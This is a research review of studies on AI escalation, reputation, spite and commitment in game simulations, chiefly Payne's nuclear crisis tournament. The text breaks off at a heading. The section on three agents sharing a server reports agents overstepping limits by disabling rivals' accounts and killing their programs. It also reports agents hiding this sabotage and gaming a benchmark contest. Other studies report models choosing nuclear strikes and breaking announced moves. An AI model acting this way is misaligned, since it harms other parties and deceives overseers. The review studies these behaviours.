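A language model can end up in a conflict that nobody trained it for, for example when a researcher asks it to play the leader of a country. If it escalates, it may be reasoning from the situation, imitating what people have written about similar conflicts, or carrying over a habit from other training. Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, ran a tournament of simulated nuclear crises in which the models wrote about 780,000 words of reasoning, some of it about their own reputations. However, the prompts already mentioned reputation, and escalating usually brought immediate gains, so the tournament is weak evidence that the models accepted losses to look tough.

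### A nuclear crisis for two players

Payne had OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash play against one another. Each pair met six times and each model played once against a copy of itself, for 21 games and 329 turns. The models led two fictional nuclear powers, loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. One country had better technology and the other had a larger army.

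Each turn went as follows:

1. Each model assessed the situation, including how credible its opponent was and how well the opponent judged the model's own credibility.
2. It predicted the opponent's next move.
3. It wrote a public signal of what it intended to do, then privately chose an action, which could be different.
4. The simulation revealed both actions, shifted territory towards the side that had escalated further, and reduced both sides' forces.

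The models chose from 30 actions, ranging from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Eight were concessions, and one returned all forces to their pre-crisis positions. The models saw a description of each action but not its score. The scores ranged from −95 to 1,000. A side won outright if its lead in territory reached 5 points.

Each model could see what its opponent had signalled and done in the last five turns. A nuclear move that went far beyond its signal stayed in the record longer. When a model chose a nuclear-level action, the simulation had a 5–15% chance of replacing it with one up to three steps higher. Only the model whose action was replaced knew that the escalation was accidental.

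Nine games had no deadline apart from a 40-turn limit. The other twelve had a deadline of 12 to 20 turns, when the side with more territory won.

### No concessions and many nuclear strikes

No model ever chose a concession. The mildest action any of them took, returning its forces to their starting positions, made up 6.9% of all choices. In 95% of games, at least one side reached the level of a tactical nuclear strike, meaning a strike on a military target.

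That figure makes nuclear use sound more constant than it was. A critique on the forum LessWrong, *strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, points out that nuclear moves made up at most 11% of any model's actions. It also objects that the accidents could only make a move more aggressive. The models reached all-out nuclear war three times. Gemini chose it once, and the other two times GPT-5.2 chose a lesser nuclear action that an accident raised to all-out war. Payne's totals still include these raised actions.

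Deadlines reversed the results. The table leaves self-play out of the wins and losses, and uses Payne's scale for the average action:

| Model | Wins–losses, no deadline | Wins–losses, deadline | Average action, no deadline | Average action, deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6–0 | 2–4 | 187 | 198 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0–4 | 6–2 | 78 | 200 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1–3 | 3–5 | 183 | 180 |

GPT-5.2 held back in games without a deadline and lost territory to opponents that had learned to expect this. With a deadline, it became as aggressive as the others. In one game, the side with more territory after turn 15 would win a mining concession. GPT-5.2 was behind on that turn, wrote that "there is no future turn to recover", and won by using a nuclear weapon.

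Payne acknowledges that the deadlines came with particular scenarios, so the deadlines themselves may not have caused the change. Two of the four deadline scenarios threatened the player's survival, and one of these told the model that "all options must be considered" when the alternative is national annihilation. Payne suspects that GPT-5.2's usual restraint comes from training on human feedback, but nobody outside OpenAI can check this.

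Payne also reports that high mutual credibility sped up conflict. The evidence is the three games in which a model played itself:

| Players | How credible they found each other | First nuclear-level move | Length of game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two copies of Claude | High | Turn 4 | 7 turns |
| Two copies of GPT-5.2 | High | Turn 6 | 40 turns |
| Two copies of Gemini | Low | Turn 1 | 9 turns |

The Claude game fits the claim, but the GPT-5.2 game doesn't. The GPT-5.2 players also found each other credible, yet they never went beyond announcing that they were considering nuclear weapons. The Gemini players, who distrusted each other, made a nuclear-level move before either of the other pairs. Each pair played only one game, and the scenarios differed, so these results are very weak evidence about the effect of credibility.

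### Whether the models were building reputations

The models sometimes reasoned explicitly about reputation. In its game against a copy of itself, Claude wrote that if it backed down, "every rival worldwide will see that sustained pressure can defeat my resolve". It then chose a campaign of several nuclear strikes. In another game, Gemini wrote, "My reputation for unpredictability is a tool, not just a trait." In *Shall we play a game?*, a summary for general readers, Payne (2026) concludes that the models "actively cultivate reputations, then exploit them".

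But the prompts already contained much of this language. The scenario in Claude's game included a warning to the established power that appearing weak would embolden challengers worldwide. Gemini played a leader whose profile described unpredictable behaviour that kept adversaries guessing. In a third scenario, three allies had said they would reconsider their commitments if the player backed down, and four other countries were deciding which side to join. The models also had to assess credibility on every turn in every scenario.

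Payne responds that the three models played very differently with the same prompts, so the prompts can't have determined their behaviour. This is a good argument that the models have different styles, but it doesn't show that any of them would have thought about reputation if the prompts hadn't mentioned it.

The accidents provide better evidence. After one of them, Gemini reasoned that its opponent now overestimated its willingness to take risks, and wrote, "I will leverage this 'madman' perception to solidify my territorial gains". The scenarios don't mention accidents, so Gemini seems to have applied a familiar idea from Cold War strategy to a new situation. No model ever told its opponent that an escalation was unintended, although the prompts asked them to consider it. This silence could have been an attempt to look dangerous, or the models could have ignored the option.

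Whatever the models wrote, their escalation mostly fails the first condition for reputation-building, that the act leaves the agent worse off in the short term. The side that escalated further gained territory, so a model could benefit from a nuclear threat on the same turn. One copy of Claude trailed by 3.95 points on turn 5 of its self-play game. On turn 7, it threatened to strike cities while its opponent made a lesser nuclear threat, and it won the game. Escalation could also hurt the side that chose it, since two sides that both used tactical nuclear weapons each lost about 23% of their conventional forces that turn. But a model playing only to win would often have escalated even against an opponent with no memory.

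The scoring may also explain why no model made a concession. Under the published rules, a side that conceded would lose more ground than one that only returned its forces to their starting positions, and would get nothing obvious in return. Payne instead suggests that the models may have seen any concession as "reputationally catastrophic", or that training makes it harder for them to learn to give in.

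The timing also doesn't fit reputation-building. Several of GPT-5.2's largest escalations came in the last two turns before a deadline, when it could still win territory but had almost no time left to benefit from frightening its opponent. A model playing a national leader might account for how the allies in the story would react, but those allies never did anything in the simulation and no game affected the next, so only the opponent could respond.

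Opponents paid attention to one another's records. Claude, for example, noticed that GPT-5.2 often failed to act on its threats and took this as a sign that it could safely escalate. But opponents de-escalated only slightly more often when the model threatening them had a better record of following through. GPT-5.2 made 241 conditional threats, while Claude made 34 and carried them out more consistently. Opponents de-escalated on the next turn after 27% of GPT-5.2's threats and 29% of Claude's. Payne doesn't report how often opponents de-escalated when nobody had threatened them, so we can't tell whether the threats had any effect.

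Payne claims that Claude built up trust and then exploited it. Claude's milder actions matched its signals 84% of the time, while 60–70% of its stronger actions went beyond them. Some of this pattern would appear without any plan, because an action that goes beyond its signal is more likely to be a strong one. Also, neither side saw the other's signal until both had moved, so a false signal couldn't mislead an opponent about the action that went with it. Claude did sometimes write that an opponent would expect restraint because of Claude's earlier moves. In those cases, it was taking advantage of a reputation it already had, for mildness rather than toughness.

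Nobody trained the models for this game. GPT-5.2's attacks near deadlines look like reasoning from the rules, because it wrote out the relevant rule and then acted on it. The language of resolve and credibility probably comes from both the prompts and Cold War texts in the models' training data. Researchers could test for a reputational motive by removing the watching allies from the scenarios, wiping the opponent's memory after each turn, and checking whether the models escalate less. They would also need far more than 21 games, and newer models, since the three developers have replaced the ones Payne tested.

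### Crises with different goals and no future

The closest thing to a replication produced much less escalation. League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, had AI players lead two nuclear-armed countries in a border dispute. The players set their own aims and described their moves freely instead of choosing from a menu. They avoided war but carried out nuclear demonstrations. When the researchers gave one side new tactical nuclear weapons, the players again avoided war, this time without demonstrations. They used nuclear weapons only after the researchers told that side to resolve the dispute on its own terms.

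League and Dawson suspect that escalation comes from the game's objectives. They contrast this with the view of the analysts Ankit Panda and Andrew Reddie that models escalate because their training text contains much more about coercion and deterrence than about de-escalation. But League and Dawson ran each version only a few times, and acknowledge they can't tell whether the lack of set goals or the free choice of moves explains why their results differ from Payne's.

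Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, tested models in a situation where reputation could not matter. Each model made a single decision, in the last round of a crisis against an opponent without nuclear weapons. A nuclear launch would win the game for certain, and nobody could retaliate. In one version, the model's side was so far ahead that it would win anyway. These are the launch rates for that version in English, with 30 runs per model:

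| Model | Launched |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, Mistral Large 3, Qwen3-Max and DeepSeek V3.2 | 100% each |
| Gemini Flash 3 | 79% |
| Gemini Pro 3.1 | 53% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 40% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0% |

So most of these models would launch even with no later opponent to impress. They include GPT-5.2, the most restrained model in Payne's games without a deadline. The prompt encouraged launching by presenting the decision as an academic game and stating that the country's leaders expected to win. It didn't mention civilians or ethics.

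The language of the prompt affected some models. Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40% of runs in English but never in Japanese. When Touchent kept the prompt in English and told the model which language to reason in, it launched 93% of the time when reasoning in English and 37% when reasoning in Japanese. The payoffs were the same in both cases, so a model responding only to payoffs would have made the same choice. The difference suggests that the model was drawing on associations from its training text in each language. The four models shown in the table as always launching did so almost as often in every language tested.

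*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) compares a model's choices in a basic version of each crisis with its choices when the prompt also describes the threat as existential or mentions particular weapons. Researchers could adapt this design to study reputation. Adding or removing a sentence about who will hear of the decision would show whether an audience makes models more aggressive.

### Three agents with incompatible tasks

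Agents can also come into conflict while doing ordinary work. In the same project as its pricing game, Anthropic gave three copies of a model access to the same server. Each had to rewrite the same Python program in a different language, and at first none knew about the others. The researchers ran 120 four-hour episodes with each of several Claude models.

Every model tested soon assumed that the other agents were getting in its way on purpose. The agents disabled one another's accounts and wrote scripts that repeatedly shut down their rivals' programs. In many episodes, one agent ended the conflict by locking the others out, while in other episodes all but one gave up.

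The agents didn't need a reputational motive to shut down rivals' programs. Doing so protected their own programs immediately, whether or not the rivals learned anything from it. Some agents also tried to hide what they were doing, whereas an agent that wanted to be known for retaliating would want its victims to know who had attacked them. A copy of Opus 4.6 planned to make its Rust program identify itself as a TypeScript one, so that the TypeScript agent's script would leave it alone. A copy of Opus 4.8 disguised a script for killing rival programs as a routine health monitor.

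With Mythos 5, the newest of these models, 98% of episodes ended in a truce, meaning that all three agents agreed on a way to settle the conflict. Most episodes with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or were never settled. In many of the episodes that ended in a truce, the agents worked out that the others had conflicting instructions and weren't hostile. They apologised, removed their malicious code and asked for a human to step in.

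In some episodes, one agent first locked the others out and later reversed this as part of a truce, so the 98% figure doesn't mean that Mythos 5 rarely escalated. Anthropic warns that more capable models can take forceful action more quickly.

In several Mythos 5 episodes, the agents settled their conflict with a contest over which version of the program performed best. In one, the Rust agent looked for tests that would seem neutral but favour Rust, while taking care not to be seen as "metric shopping". The other agents lost and accepted the result. The Rust agent's concern about how it looked to the others helped produce a settlement.

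Thinking about the other side's motives seems to have helped these agents stop fighting. The models in Payne's tournament thought about their opponent's motives every turn and still escalated. One likely reason is that each side in Payne's game could gain territory only if the other lost it. The agents on the server could all avoid wasted work by stopping, and they could refer the disagreement to a human. They were also copies of the same model, which may have made it easier to agree.

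Anthropic doesn't describe any training that rewarded sabotage. It explains that agents keep working until they finish or hit a roadblock, and that newer models are better at clearing roadblocks themselves. The agents may have extended that habit to other agents that were in their way. They seem more likely to have worked out the truces during the episode, since truces often followed a change in what an agent believed about the others.

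### When the game is likelier to end

An agent that builds a reputation should care how much of the game is left. Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025), in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, tested whether language models do. They entered models in tournaments of the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma alongside ten classic strategies, such as tit-for-tat. The prompt told each model to maximize its total score and gave the chance that the match would end after each round. These are the percentages of moves on which the two more advanced models cooperated:

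| Chance of ending after each round | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 85% | 88% |
| 25% | 77% | 87% |
| 75% | 2% | 96% |

With the usual payoffs, which the tournament used, steady cooperation needs at least a one-half chance of another round, and Gemini's behaviour fits that threshold. Gemini must have been responding to the stated chance that the match would end, because its partners' defections can't explain the drop to 2%. About three quarters of the moves in such short matches are opening moves, which a model chooses before seeing its partner move.

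GPT-4o mini cooperated even more when fewer rounds lay ahead. It also donated almost every time in Zhu and colleagues' gossip experiment, however little later rounds counted. Its cooperation in both studies looks like a general habit from training rather than an attempt to gain in later rounds.

Payne and Alloui-Cros argue that the models reasoned about each match instead of recalling an answer. One of their reasons is that games between language models hardly appear in the literature the models learned from. They also found that Gemini mentioned the time horizon in nearly all the explanations they sampled from the shortest matches. But Gemini may have been applying a textbook result, as some of Zhu and colleagues' models may have.

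The experiment shows that a model can consider how long an interaction may continue, which it would need to do to build a reputation sensibly. Like other Prisoner's Dilemma experiments, it doesn't test whether a model would escalate at a loss to itself. Each model also saw only its history with its current partner, so no player could gain a reputation with observers.

The same pattern didn't appear in Payne's nuclear crises, where GPT-5.2 changed its play most when it had a deadline and Gemini 3 Flash's average action stayed almost the same. These models were newer, and a fixed deadline is different from a chance of ending after each round. Still, the contrast is a reason not to assume that a developer's models will respond to a game's expected length the same way in every game.

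### Announcing one move and making another

A threat can deter an opponent only if the opponent takes it seriously, so it matters whether agents usually do what they announce. In *When Agents Lie*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5.2, Llama 4 Maverick and Claude Opus 4.6 in six games, each with five agents and ten rounds. In each round, every agent wrote a private plan, announced a move to the group and then chose its actual move. The agents then rated their trust in one another from 1 to 5, and saw their own ratings when planning the next round.

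How often agents made a different move from the one they had announced depended heavily on the game. Claude never did this in a game where everyone's reward depended on the lowest effort in the group, while Llama did it 98.6% of the time in a game where going to a bar is fun only if fewer than half the group go. In the conditions where this happened most, the agents had usually written in their private plans that they would announce one move and make another. Shi and colleagues caution that a written plan may not reflect the process that produced the move.

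Agents sometimes broke their announcements in ways that helped the group. In one game, five diners split a bill equally, which tempts each of them to order an expensive meal. Llama agents typically announced that they would order expensive meals and then ordered cheap ones, which left the whole group better off. GPT-5.2 agents announced cheap meals and then ordered expensive ones. They kept breaking their word in at least 90% of cases, even though they rated their trust in one another close to the minimum throughout.

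An agent that valued a reputation for honesty would have the most reason to keep its word at the start, when it has the most rounds left to benefit. In the dining game, Claude instead broke every announcement in the first round and only 6% in the second, after seeing the results. In a game about contributing to a shared pool, both Claude and GPT-5.2 started by breaking nearly all their announcements and became mostly honest over the following rounds. This looks more like in-context adaptation to disappointing results than an early investment in reputation. Claude still kept its word more than 90% of the time in the last round of the shared-pool game, when a reputation could no longer benefit it.

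These announcements were about ordinary moves, so the study doesn't show whether the models would carry out a costly threat. But it suggests that threats may work better on some models than on others. In groups that mixed models from different developers, some agents treated announcements as commitments while others ignored them. The resulting differences in payoff appeared in the first round and lasted through all ten. An agent that threatened a model that ignores announcements would probably have to carry out the threat before it had any effect.

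## Telling reputation-building from spite, fairness and commitment

Suppose the machine seller refuses yet another offer of 70. It may want later buyers to expect refusals, which is reputation-building. It may dislike getting a smaller share of the gain than the buyer (inequity aversion), or value the buyer's loss for its own sake (spite). It may be carrying out a minimum price that its owner fixed in advance (commitment), or repeating a pattern from its training (habit). One refusal fits all five motives, but they predict different behaviour when an experimenter changes the situation:

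| Motive | Nobody can learn of the act | No later meetings remain | The other side did nothing wrong | The act becomes more costly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reputation-building | Stops | Stops | Usually stops, unless it pays to look dangerous to everyone | Stops once the loss exceeds the expected later gain |
| Spite | Continues | Continues | Continues, unless the agent is spiteful only towards wrongdoers | Becomes rarer |
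| Inequity aversion | Continues | Continues | Continues if the agent is behind | Becomes rarer |
| Commitment | Continues | Continues | Depends on the rule | Continues, up to any limit in the rule |
| Habit | Continues if the situation looks familiar | Continues if the situation looks familiar | Depends on what the agent learned from | Changes little, or erratically |

Researchers can distinguish reputation-building from spite, fairness and commitment by hiding the agent's escalation from future opponents and by leaving no later rounds to play. Removing the provocation and reducing the agent's own payoff from escalating help to distinguish the other three motives from one another.

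An agent can have several motives at once, so a partial change in its behavior is informative too. If a seller refuses 30% of low offers when later buyers will know and 15% when they won't, about half of its public refusals seem to depend on the audience. Human participants in *Rejection of unfair offers can be driven by negative emotions* (2012) showed a similar mixture, refusing some unfair offers in private and significantly more in public.

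### Two ways of caring about another's payoff

The standard formula for inequity aversion comes from Fehr and Schmidt (1999), in *A Theory of Fairness, Competition, and Cooperation*. If player i gets x_i and player j gets x_j, then i's utility is

U_i = x_i − α max(x_j − x_i, 0) − β max(x_i − x_j, 0)

The α term is the loss from being behind, and the β term is the loss from being ahead. Fehr and Schmidt assume that β is no larger than α and lies between 0 and 1. A player who is behind will give up a dollar if this takes at least (1 + α)/α dollars from the other player. With an α of 4, the threshold is $1.25.

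A simple formula for spite puts a negative weight on the other player's payoff, whoever is ahead:

U_i = x_i − σ x_j

Spite and inequity aversion can be impossible to tell apart in an ultimatum game. Suppose an inequity-averse responder with an α of 1/3 and a spiteful one with a σ of 1/4 each play over a sum of 10. An offer of 1 gives the first a utility of 1 − 8/3 = −1.67 and the second 1 − 9/4 = −1.25, so both refuse and get 0. An offer of 3 gives them 1.67 and 1.25, so both accept. Both switch from refusing to accepting at exactly 2, so no offer would separate them.

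A game in which players can destroy each other's money separates spite from inequity aversion. Suppose the agent has 20, the other player has 10, and the agent can pay 1 to destroy 5 of the other's money. A spiteful agent pays because it gains 5/4 − 1 = 0.25 in utility. An inequity-averse agent doesn't, because it would lose 1 and move further ahead. If the agent has 10 and the other player has 20, both types of agent pay. Researchers who want to detect spite should therefore give the agent chances to do harm while it is ahead.

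Fehr and Schmidt rule out a negative β, which would mean that a person enjoys being better off than others. They believe some people do enjoy this, but that they have almost no effect on equilibrium behaviour in the experiments they consider. The omission matters more for AI agents, because developers may train them by rewarding whichever agent beats its rivals.

### Learning agents built to dislike inequality

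Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, built Fehr and Schmidt's formula into reinforcement learners. In a game like Clean Up, players eat apples at different moments, so comparing their rewards at a single step would mean little. Each agent instead compares running totals that fade over time. Player j's total at step t is

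e_j(t) = γλ e_j(t − 1) + r_j(t)

where r_j is the reward from the game, γ is the discount factor and λ sets how fast the past fades. Agent i then learns from this adjusted reward:

u_i = r_i − [α/(N − 1)] Σ max(e_j − e_i, 0) − [β/(N − 1)] Σ max(e_i − e_j, 0)

The sums run over the other N − 1 players. The researchers got their strongest results with α = 5 and β = 0.05. In a group of five, an agent whose total is 2 below one neighbour's loses 5/4 × 2 = 2.5 at every step until the gap closes.

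The agents could fine one another. A fine took 1 point from the agent that imposed it and 50 from its target. In Harvest, a game where apples stop regrowing if players pick too many in one place, one agent that disliked earning less than the others could, on its own, get a group of five to harvest sustainably by fining the players that took too much. But the group wasted a huge amount of reward on fines, and the same motive didn't help in another game, Clean Up, because a fine doesn't make cleaning more attractive.

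In Harvest, an agent whose reward is adjusted for inequality would have a motive to fine neighbours for overuse even if they never changed, because its adjusted reward improves as soon as the gap closes. An observer could mistake this for building a reputation for toughness, since the agent gives up points to punish and its neighbours then take less. Delaying the inequality part of the reward eliminated effective policing, because the agent had learned to punish from the immediate improvement in its reward rather than from better harvests later.

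Hughes and colleagues also ran a test in which a player could not benefit from building a reputation. Two players sit in separate rooms, and the left room has twice as many apples. The right player can press a button that removes all the left player's uncollected apples. The right player gains no apples by pressing it, and the left player cannot respond. Ordinary learning agents did not press the button, but agents penalized for having less than the other player did.

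Researchers could use agents like these to check their methods. They could build one that is inequity-averse, one that is spiteful and one that cares only about its own long-run reward, then see whether a proposed test identifies each correctly. A test that fails on agents with known motives would not be much use on a language model.

### How training could produce spite

Agents might also become spiteful without anyone intending it. Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton (2023), in *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful*, define a spiteful agent as one that is intrinsically motivated, at least under some conditions, to frustrate what others want. Their definition includes vengefulness, where the agent wants to harm those it thinks have wronged it. They suggest four ways in which training could favour such a motive:

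- **Harm earns reward directly.** If developers keep whichever agent scores highest in a group, an agent can improve its chances by lowering the others' scores.
- **Spite deters.** An agent that others know to be spiteful gets better treatment, because they expect it to accept large losses in a fight.
- **The agent imitates people.** Human examples include retaliation that doesn't benefit the person retaliating.
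- **A lesson generalises badly.** An agent that learned to punish for a good reason may punish too harshly or in the wrong situations.

Macé and colleagues offer these as hypotheses and report no experiments. The second hypothesis blurs the line between spite and reputation-building. Such an agent would go on hurting others in private and in the last round, so it would count as spiteful in every behavioural test, even though training made it spiteful because its reputation benefited it. This can only happen if opponents can tell which agents are spiteful, and Macé and colleagues cite theoretical work in which evolution doesn't favour spite when nobody can observe it.

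Training might fail to correct excessive punishment. Suppose two agents cooperate because each would punish any defection forever. Neither defects, so neither carries out the punishment, and training never penalises its harshness. The excessive punishment would appear only after deployment, when someone defects by accident.

### Commitment and habit

A committed seller and a habitual one can behave identically in all of these tests and differ only in how they came to have the same rule. Suppose one seller's owner programs a minimum price of 75 because buyers who know about it will stop offering 70. Another seller has the same minimum because its training examples came from stubborn negotiators.

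Researchers could learn about that history by training some copies of an agent in a market where buyers respond to refusals, and others in an otherwise identical market where buyers ignore them. If only the first group learns to refuse, the rule exists because of its effect on buyers. If both groups refuse, the rule came from somewhere else, such as the examples the copies started with. For example, Bergemann and colleagues' bargaining models learned to walk away by copying transcripts.

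Even if only the first group refuses, the agents may have learned a habit that worked, without deliberately committing to it. To test for deliberate commitment, researchers could let an agent choose a binding minimum price before trading starts, and vary whether buyers will see it. An agent that understands commitment should choose a higher minimum when buyers can see it, because a hidden minimum only loses deals. An agent with only a habit should choose the same minimum either way.

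Language models can pick up a pattern of behavior from very few examples. In *Interpreting and Steering LLM Agents for Social Simulations*, Fan, Murugan and colleagues (2026) put six examples of ultimatum game decisions in the prompt of Llama 3.3 70B and varied how many of them accepted the offer. The lowest offer the model usually accepted ranged from about 10 to 40 out of 100, though the payoffs never changed.

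A habit can also carry over from one game to another. In *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents* (2025), agents played a series of games and took lessons from each into the next. In a public-goods game, one agent declined to pay 10 tokens to take 30 from the lowest contributor. The paper attributes this to a lesson about fragile cooperation from a simpler game without punishment. But the agent also wrote that punishing wasn't worth the cost in that round, so the earlier lesson may not fully explain its choice.

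### A test procedure

An experiment with the machine seller could run as follows:

1. **Keep the offers the same.** The seller gets offers of 70 in every condition.
2. **Cross visibility with the future.** In half the trials, a public log will show a refusal to later buyers, and in the other half it won't. Within each half, the seller sometimes expects more buyers and sometimes knows that this one is the last.
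3. **Change the next partner.** The same buyer returns, or a new buyer arrives who has read the log, or a new buyer arrives who hasn't.
4. **Erase the buyer's memory.** The same buyer returns, but the experimenter has wiped its memory. If the buyer learns by changing its weights, the experimenter freezes them.
5. **Remove the provocation.** A random draw sets the price, so the buyer isn't responsible for a low offer.
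6. **Raise the cost.** The seller pays a fee for each refusal, which increases its loss without changing the offer.

Before it decides, the seller has to know whether a refusal will be visible or hidden. An experimenter can tell a language model this directly. A small reinforcement learner can't read instructions, so it must have experienced both kinds of refusal during training, with some signal that distinguishes them. Otherwise it will treat them alike, and the test will show only that it never had a chance to learn the difference.

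Varying both whether the model's actions are logged and whether more buyers are coming rules out a simpler explanation. The model might act differently whenever a prompt mentions that it is being recorded, in which case the log should also affect its answer to the last buyer. A reputation-builder should respond to the log only when more buyers are coming, because otherwise nobody will read it.

Changing partners and erasing memories can show whom the seller is trying to influence:

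| When the seller refuses more often | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Only when the same buyer will return and remember | It retaliates to change that partner's behaviour |
| Also when new buyers will read the log | It builds a reputation with observers |
| Only while the buyer's weights are still changing | It steers the buyer's learning |
| Equally often in every condition | Spite, inequity aversion, commitment or habit |

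Adding an impunity game as a condition would help with the last row. In this game, a responder who refuses gets nothing while the proposer keeps their share. Refusing doesn't hurt the proposer, so a spiteful responder has no reason to do it. Refusing also widens the payoff gap, which an inequity-averse responder dislikes. A responder who still refuses is probably following a rule, a habit or an emotion.

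*The private rejection of unfair offers and emotional commitment* (2009) found that 30–40% of responders still turned down unfair offers in an impunity game, compared with 60–70% in the ordinary ultimatum game. A similar share refused in the impunity game when the proposer would never learn of the refusal. The researchers take this as support for the theory that anger works as a commitment device, making people refuse regardless of the consequences and so earning them a reputation over time. *Social preferences trump emotions in human responses to unfair offers* (2023) contrasts this theory with the view that people refuse because they prefer the result. A language model trained on human writing could copy the refusals whichever explanation is right.

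### How many trials a test needs

Suppose a model truly refuses 30% of low offers when later buyers will know and 15% when they won't. To have an 80% chance of detecting this at the usual 5% significance level, an experimenter needs this many trials in each condition:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [0.30 × 0.70 + 0.15 × 0.85] / (0.30 − 0.15)² ≈ 118

So about 120 trials per condition are enough. Smaller effects require many more, about 1,250 per condition for a difference between 30% and 25%.

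It takes more trials to show that visibility affects refusals only when more buyers will follow. If the model refuses 30% of the time when its refusal is visible and more buyers will follow, and 15% of the time in the other three conditions, the same calculation gives about 210 trials per condition.

These figures assume independent trials, but decisions within one game usually resemble one another. If each game supplies ten decisions with a correlation of 0.2, the experimenter needs 2.8 times as many decisions, or about 330 from 33 games in each condition. For agents trained from scratch, many trials with one agent can't replace further training runs. In the pricing experiments, language models trained in the same way differed from run to run, so an experimenter would have learned little about the others from 1,000 trials with one of them.

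### Language models with and without an audience

*Outraged AI* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2025) gives the clearest evidence of punishment without a reputational motive. Four language models and more than a thousand people played an anonymous game that was never repeated. An observer with 10 points saw one player divide 30 points with another, and could pay between 0 and 9 points to reduce the divider's earnings to zero. Nobody could reward the observer later for punishing. The models still punished more often than people did, and most responded less to the cost. GPT-3.5, the oldest of the four, punished more often as the cost rose.

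Inequity aversion doesn't explain the pattern well. In Fehr and Schmidt's theory, an observer with 10 points benefits from punishing because it removes the divider's lead. That lead is 5 points after an equal split, 6 after a split of 16 to 14, and 10 after a split of 20 to 10, so the appeal of punishing should rise four times as much between the second and third splits as between the first and second. Instead, the models' punishment jumped between the equal split and 16 to 14, then stayed about level. A rule of punishing any unequal split fits better, and models could have learned such a rule from human writing about fairness.

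Not all models follow such a rule. *Investigating Prosocial Behavior Theory in LLM Agents under Policy-Induced Inequities* (2025) tested five models in a very similar game. DeepSeek-V3 punished the most and most consistently, while Qwen 2.5 rarely punished.

*SODE* (Jung, Oh and colleagues, 2026) directly compared visible and hidden choices. Five small open models played single rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma after being told either that future opponents would see their choice or that it was anonymous. When the choice was visible, models trained to reason at length cooperated 11.6 percentage points more often, and ordinary instruction-following models 3.9 points more often. With about 1,000 trials per group, half of them visible, chance alone would fairly often produce a gap of 3.9 points but very rarely one of 11.6.

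This is good evidence that some models respond to an audience, but they tried to look cooperative rather than tough, which has little to do with escalation. Each trial was a single round, so the experiment can't rule out that the models respond to any mention of being recorded. Repeating it while telling the models that no further games will follow would test that.

*Towards Predictive Models of Strategic Behaviour in Large Language Model Agents* (Cuhel, Za and Panos, 2026) used a control to test why models seem to treat copies of themselves specially. When told that a stranger's choices were just as closely correlated with its own, the model cooperated with the stranger as much as it did with a copy. The models were therefore responding to the correlation rather than to the partner's identity.

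### What models do in the last round

An agent that is building a reputation should change its behavior in the last round, but the direction depends on the game. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, an agent that cooperated to keep its partner's goodwill should defect. In an ultimatum game or Chicken, an agent that acted tough to impress others should accept the low offer or swerve. Testing the same agent in both kinds of game would distinguish reputation-building from a tendency to become more aggressive near any ending, as GPT-5.2 seemed to in Payne's crises. Most published tests cover only cooperation.

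The largest study, *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026), includes 7,668 ten-round games of cooperation played by 25 models, with prompts that stated the number of rounds. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated 87% of the time in the first round and more than 54% of the time through round nine, then never in round ten. Claude Opus 4.6 started at nearly 100% and still cooperated 57% of the time in the last round. GPT-5 Nano almost never cooperated. People typically cooperate 10–20% of the time in the last round of such games.

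Gemini's sudden change is what we would expect from a model that cooperates to influence its partner, although in theory a purely self-interested player would never cooperate in this game. Zhu and colleagues prove that a known last round in their donation game removes the reason to help in every earlier round too, by the same backward reasoning that Selten applied to the chain store. A model that cooperates until round nine may expect its partner not to reason that far ahead.

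Claude's 57% cooperation rate in the last round is harder to interpret. Affonso suggests that the model may value cooperation for its own sake, but can't rule out that it doesn't reason backward from the last round in this game. The decline from 100% may also reflect its opponents' moves rather than the game ending. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 93% of the time after its partner cooperated and 4.5% of the time after its partner defected, and it played against fixed strategies, some of which always defect. If 60% of its opponents cooperated in round nine, those two rates alone would produce about 57% in round ten. Researchers could isolate the effect of the ending by comparing last rounds with earlier rounds that followed the same moves.

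Other studies compare whole games with different endings. *Beyond Nash Equilibrium* (2025) tells models either that the game has a fixed length or that each round will be followed by another with a certain probability. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) shows why this comparison isn't enough by itself. A model with 32 billion parameters cooperated by 1.8 to 3.3 tokens more when the game had no fixed end, but when the end was fixed and known, its cooperation didn't drop in the last round. The paper concludes that the model had retrieved a general association between open-ended games and cooperation rather than working out what each round was worth. Smaller models behaved the same with either ending.

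*Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (2026) tests agents in a game with a known final round and a forced betrayal. Two agents each choose an amount, with payoffs like those of two firms deciding how much to produce. They do best together at 3.75 each, and the competitive outcome is 5 each. When the experimenters made one agent jump to 5.625, the other raised its own amount to 5. When they then made the first agent drop to 2.5 as an apology, the other returned to 3.75. In the final round, an agent chose exactly the amount that earned it the most in that round, so it had probably held back earlier to benefit in later rounds.

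The paper explains the response to the betrayal as inequity aversion and calculates a weight that fits it, but it is easy to find a weight that fits a single choice. The agent chose 5, which is also the competitive amount, so it may just as well have been falling back on that. By the game's payoff formula, choosing 5 instead of the most profitable reply reduced its profit in that round by less than half a percent, so this was hardly a costly punishment.

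A last-round test also fails if the players don't know which round is last. *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) had to correct its first version for this reason. That version judged models against what theory predicts for a known ending, but the prompts never mentioned that every game lasted 15 rounds. The models' cooperation stayed around 90% throughout, but this doesn't show whether they would defect if they knew which round was last.

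### Evidence from inside the agent

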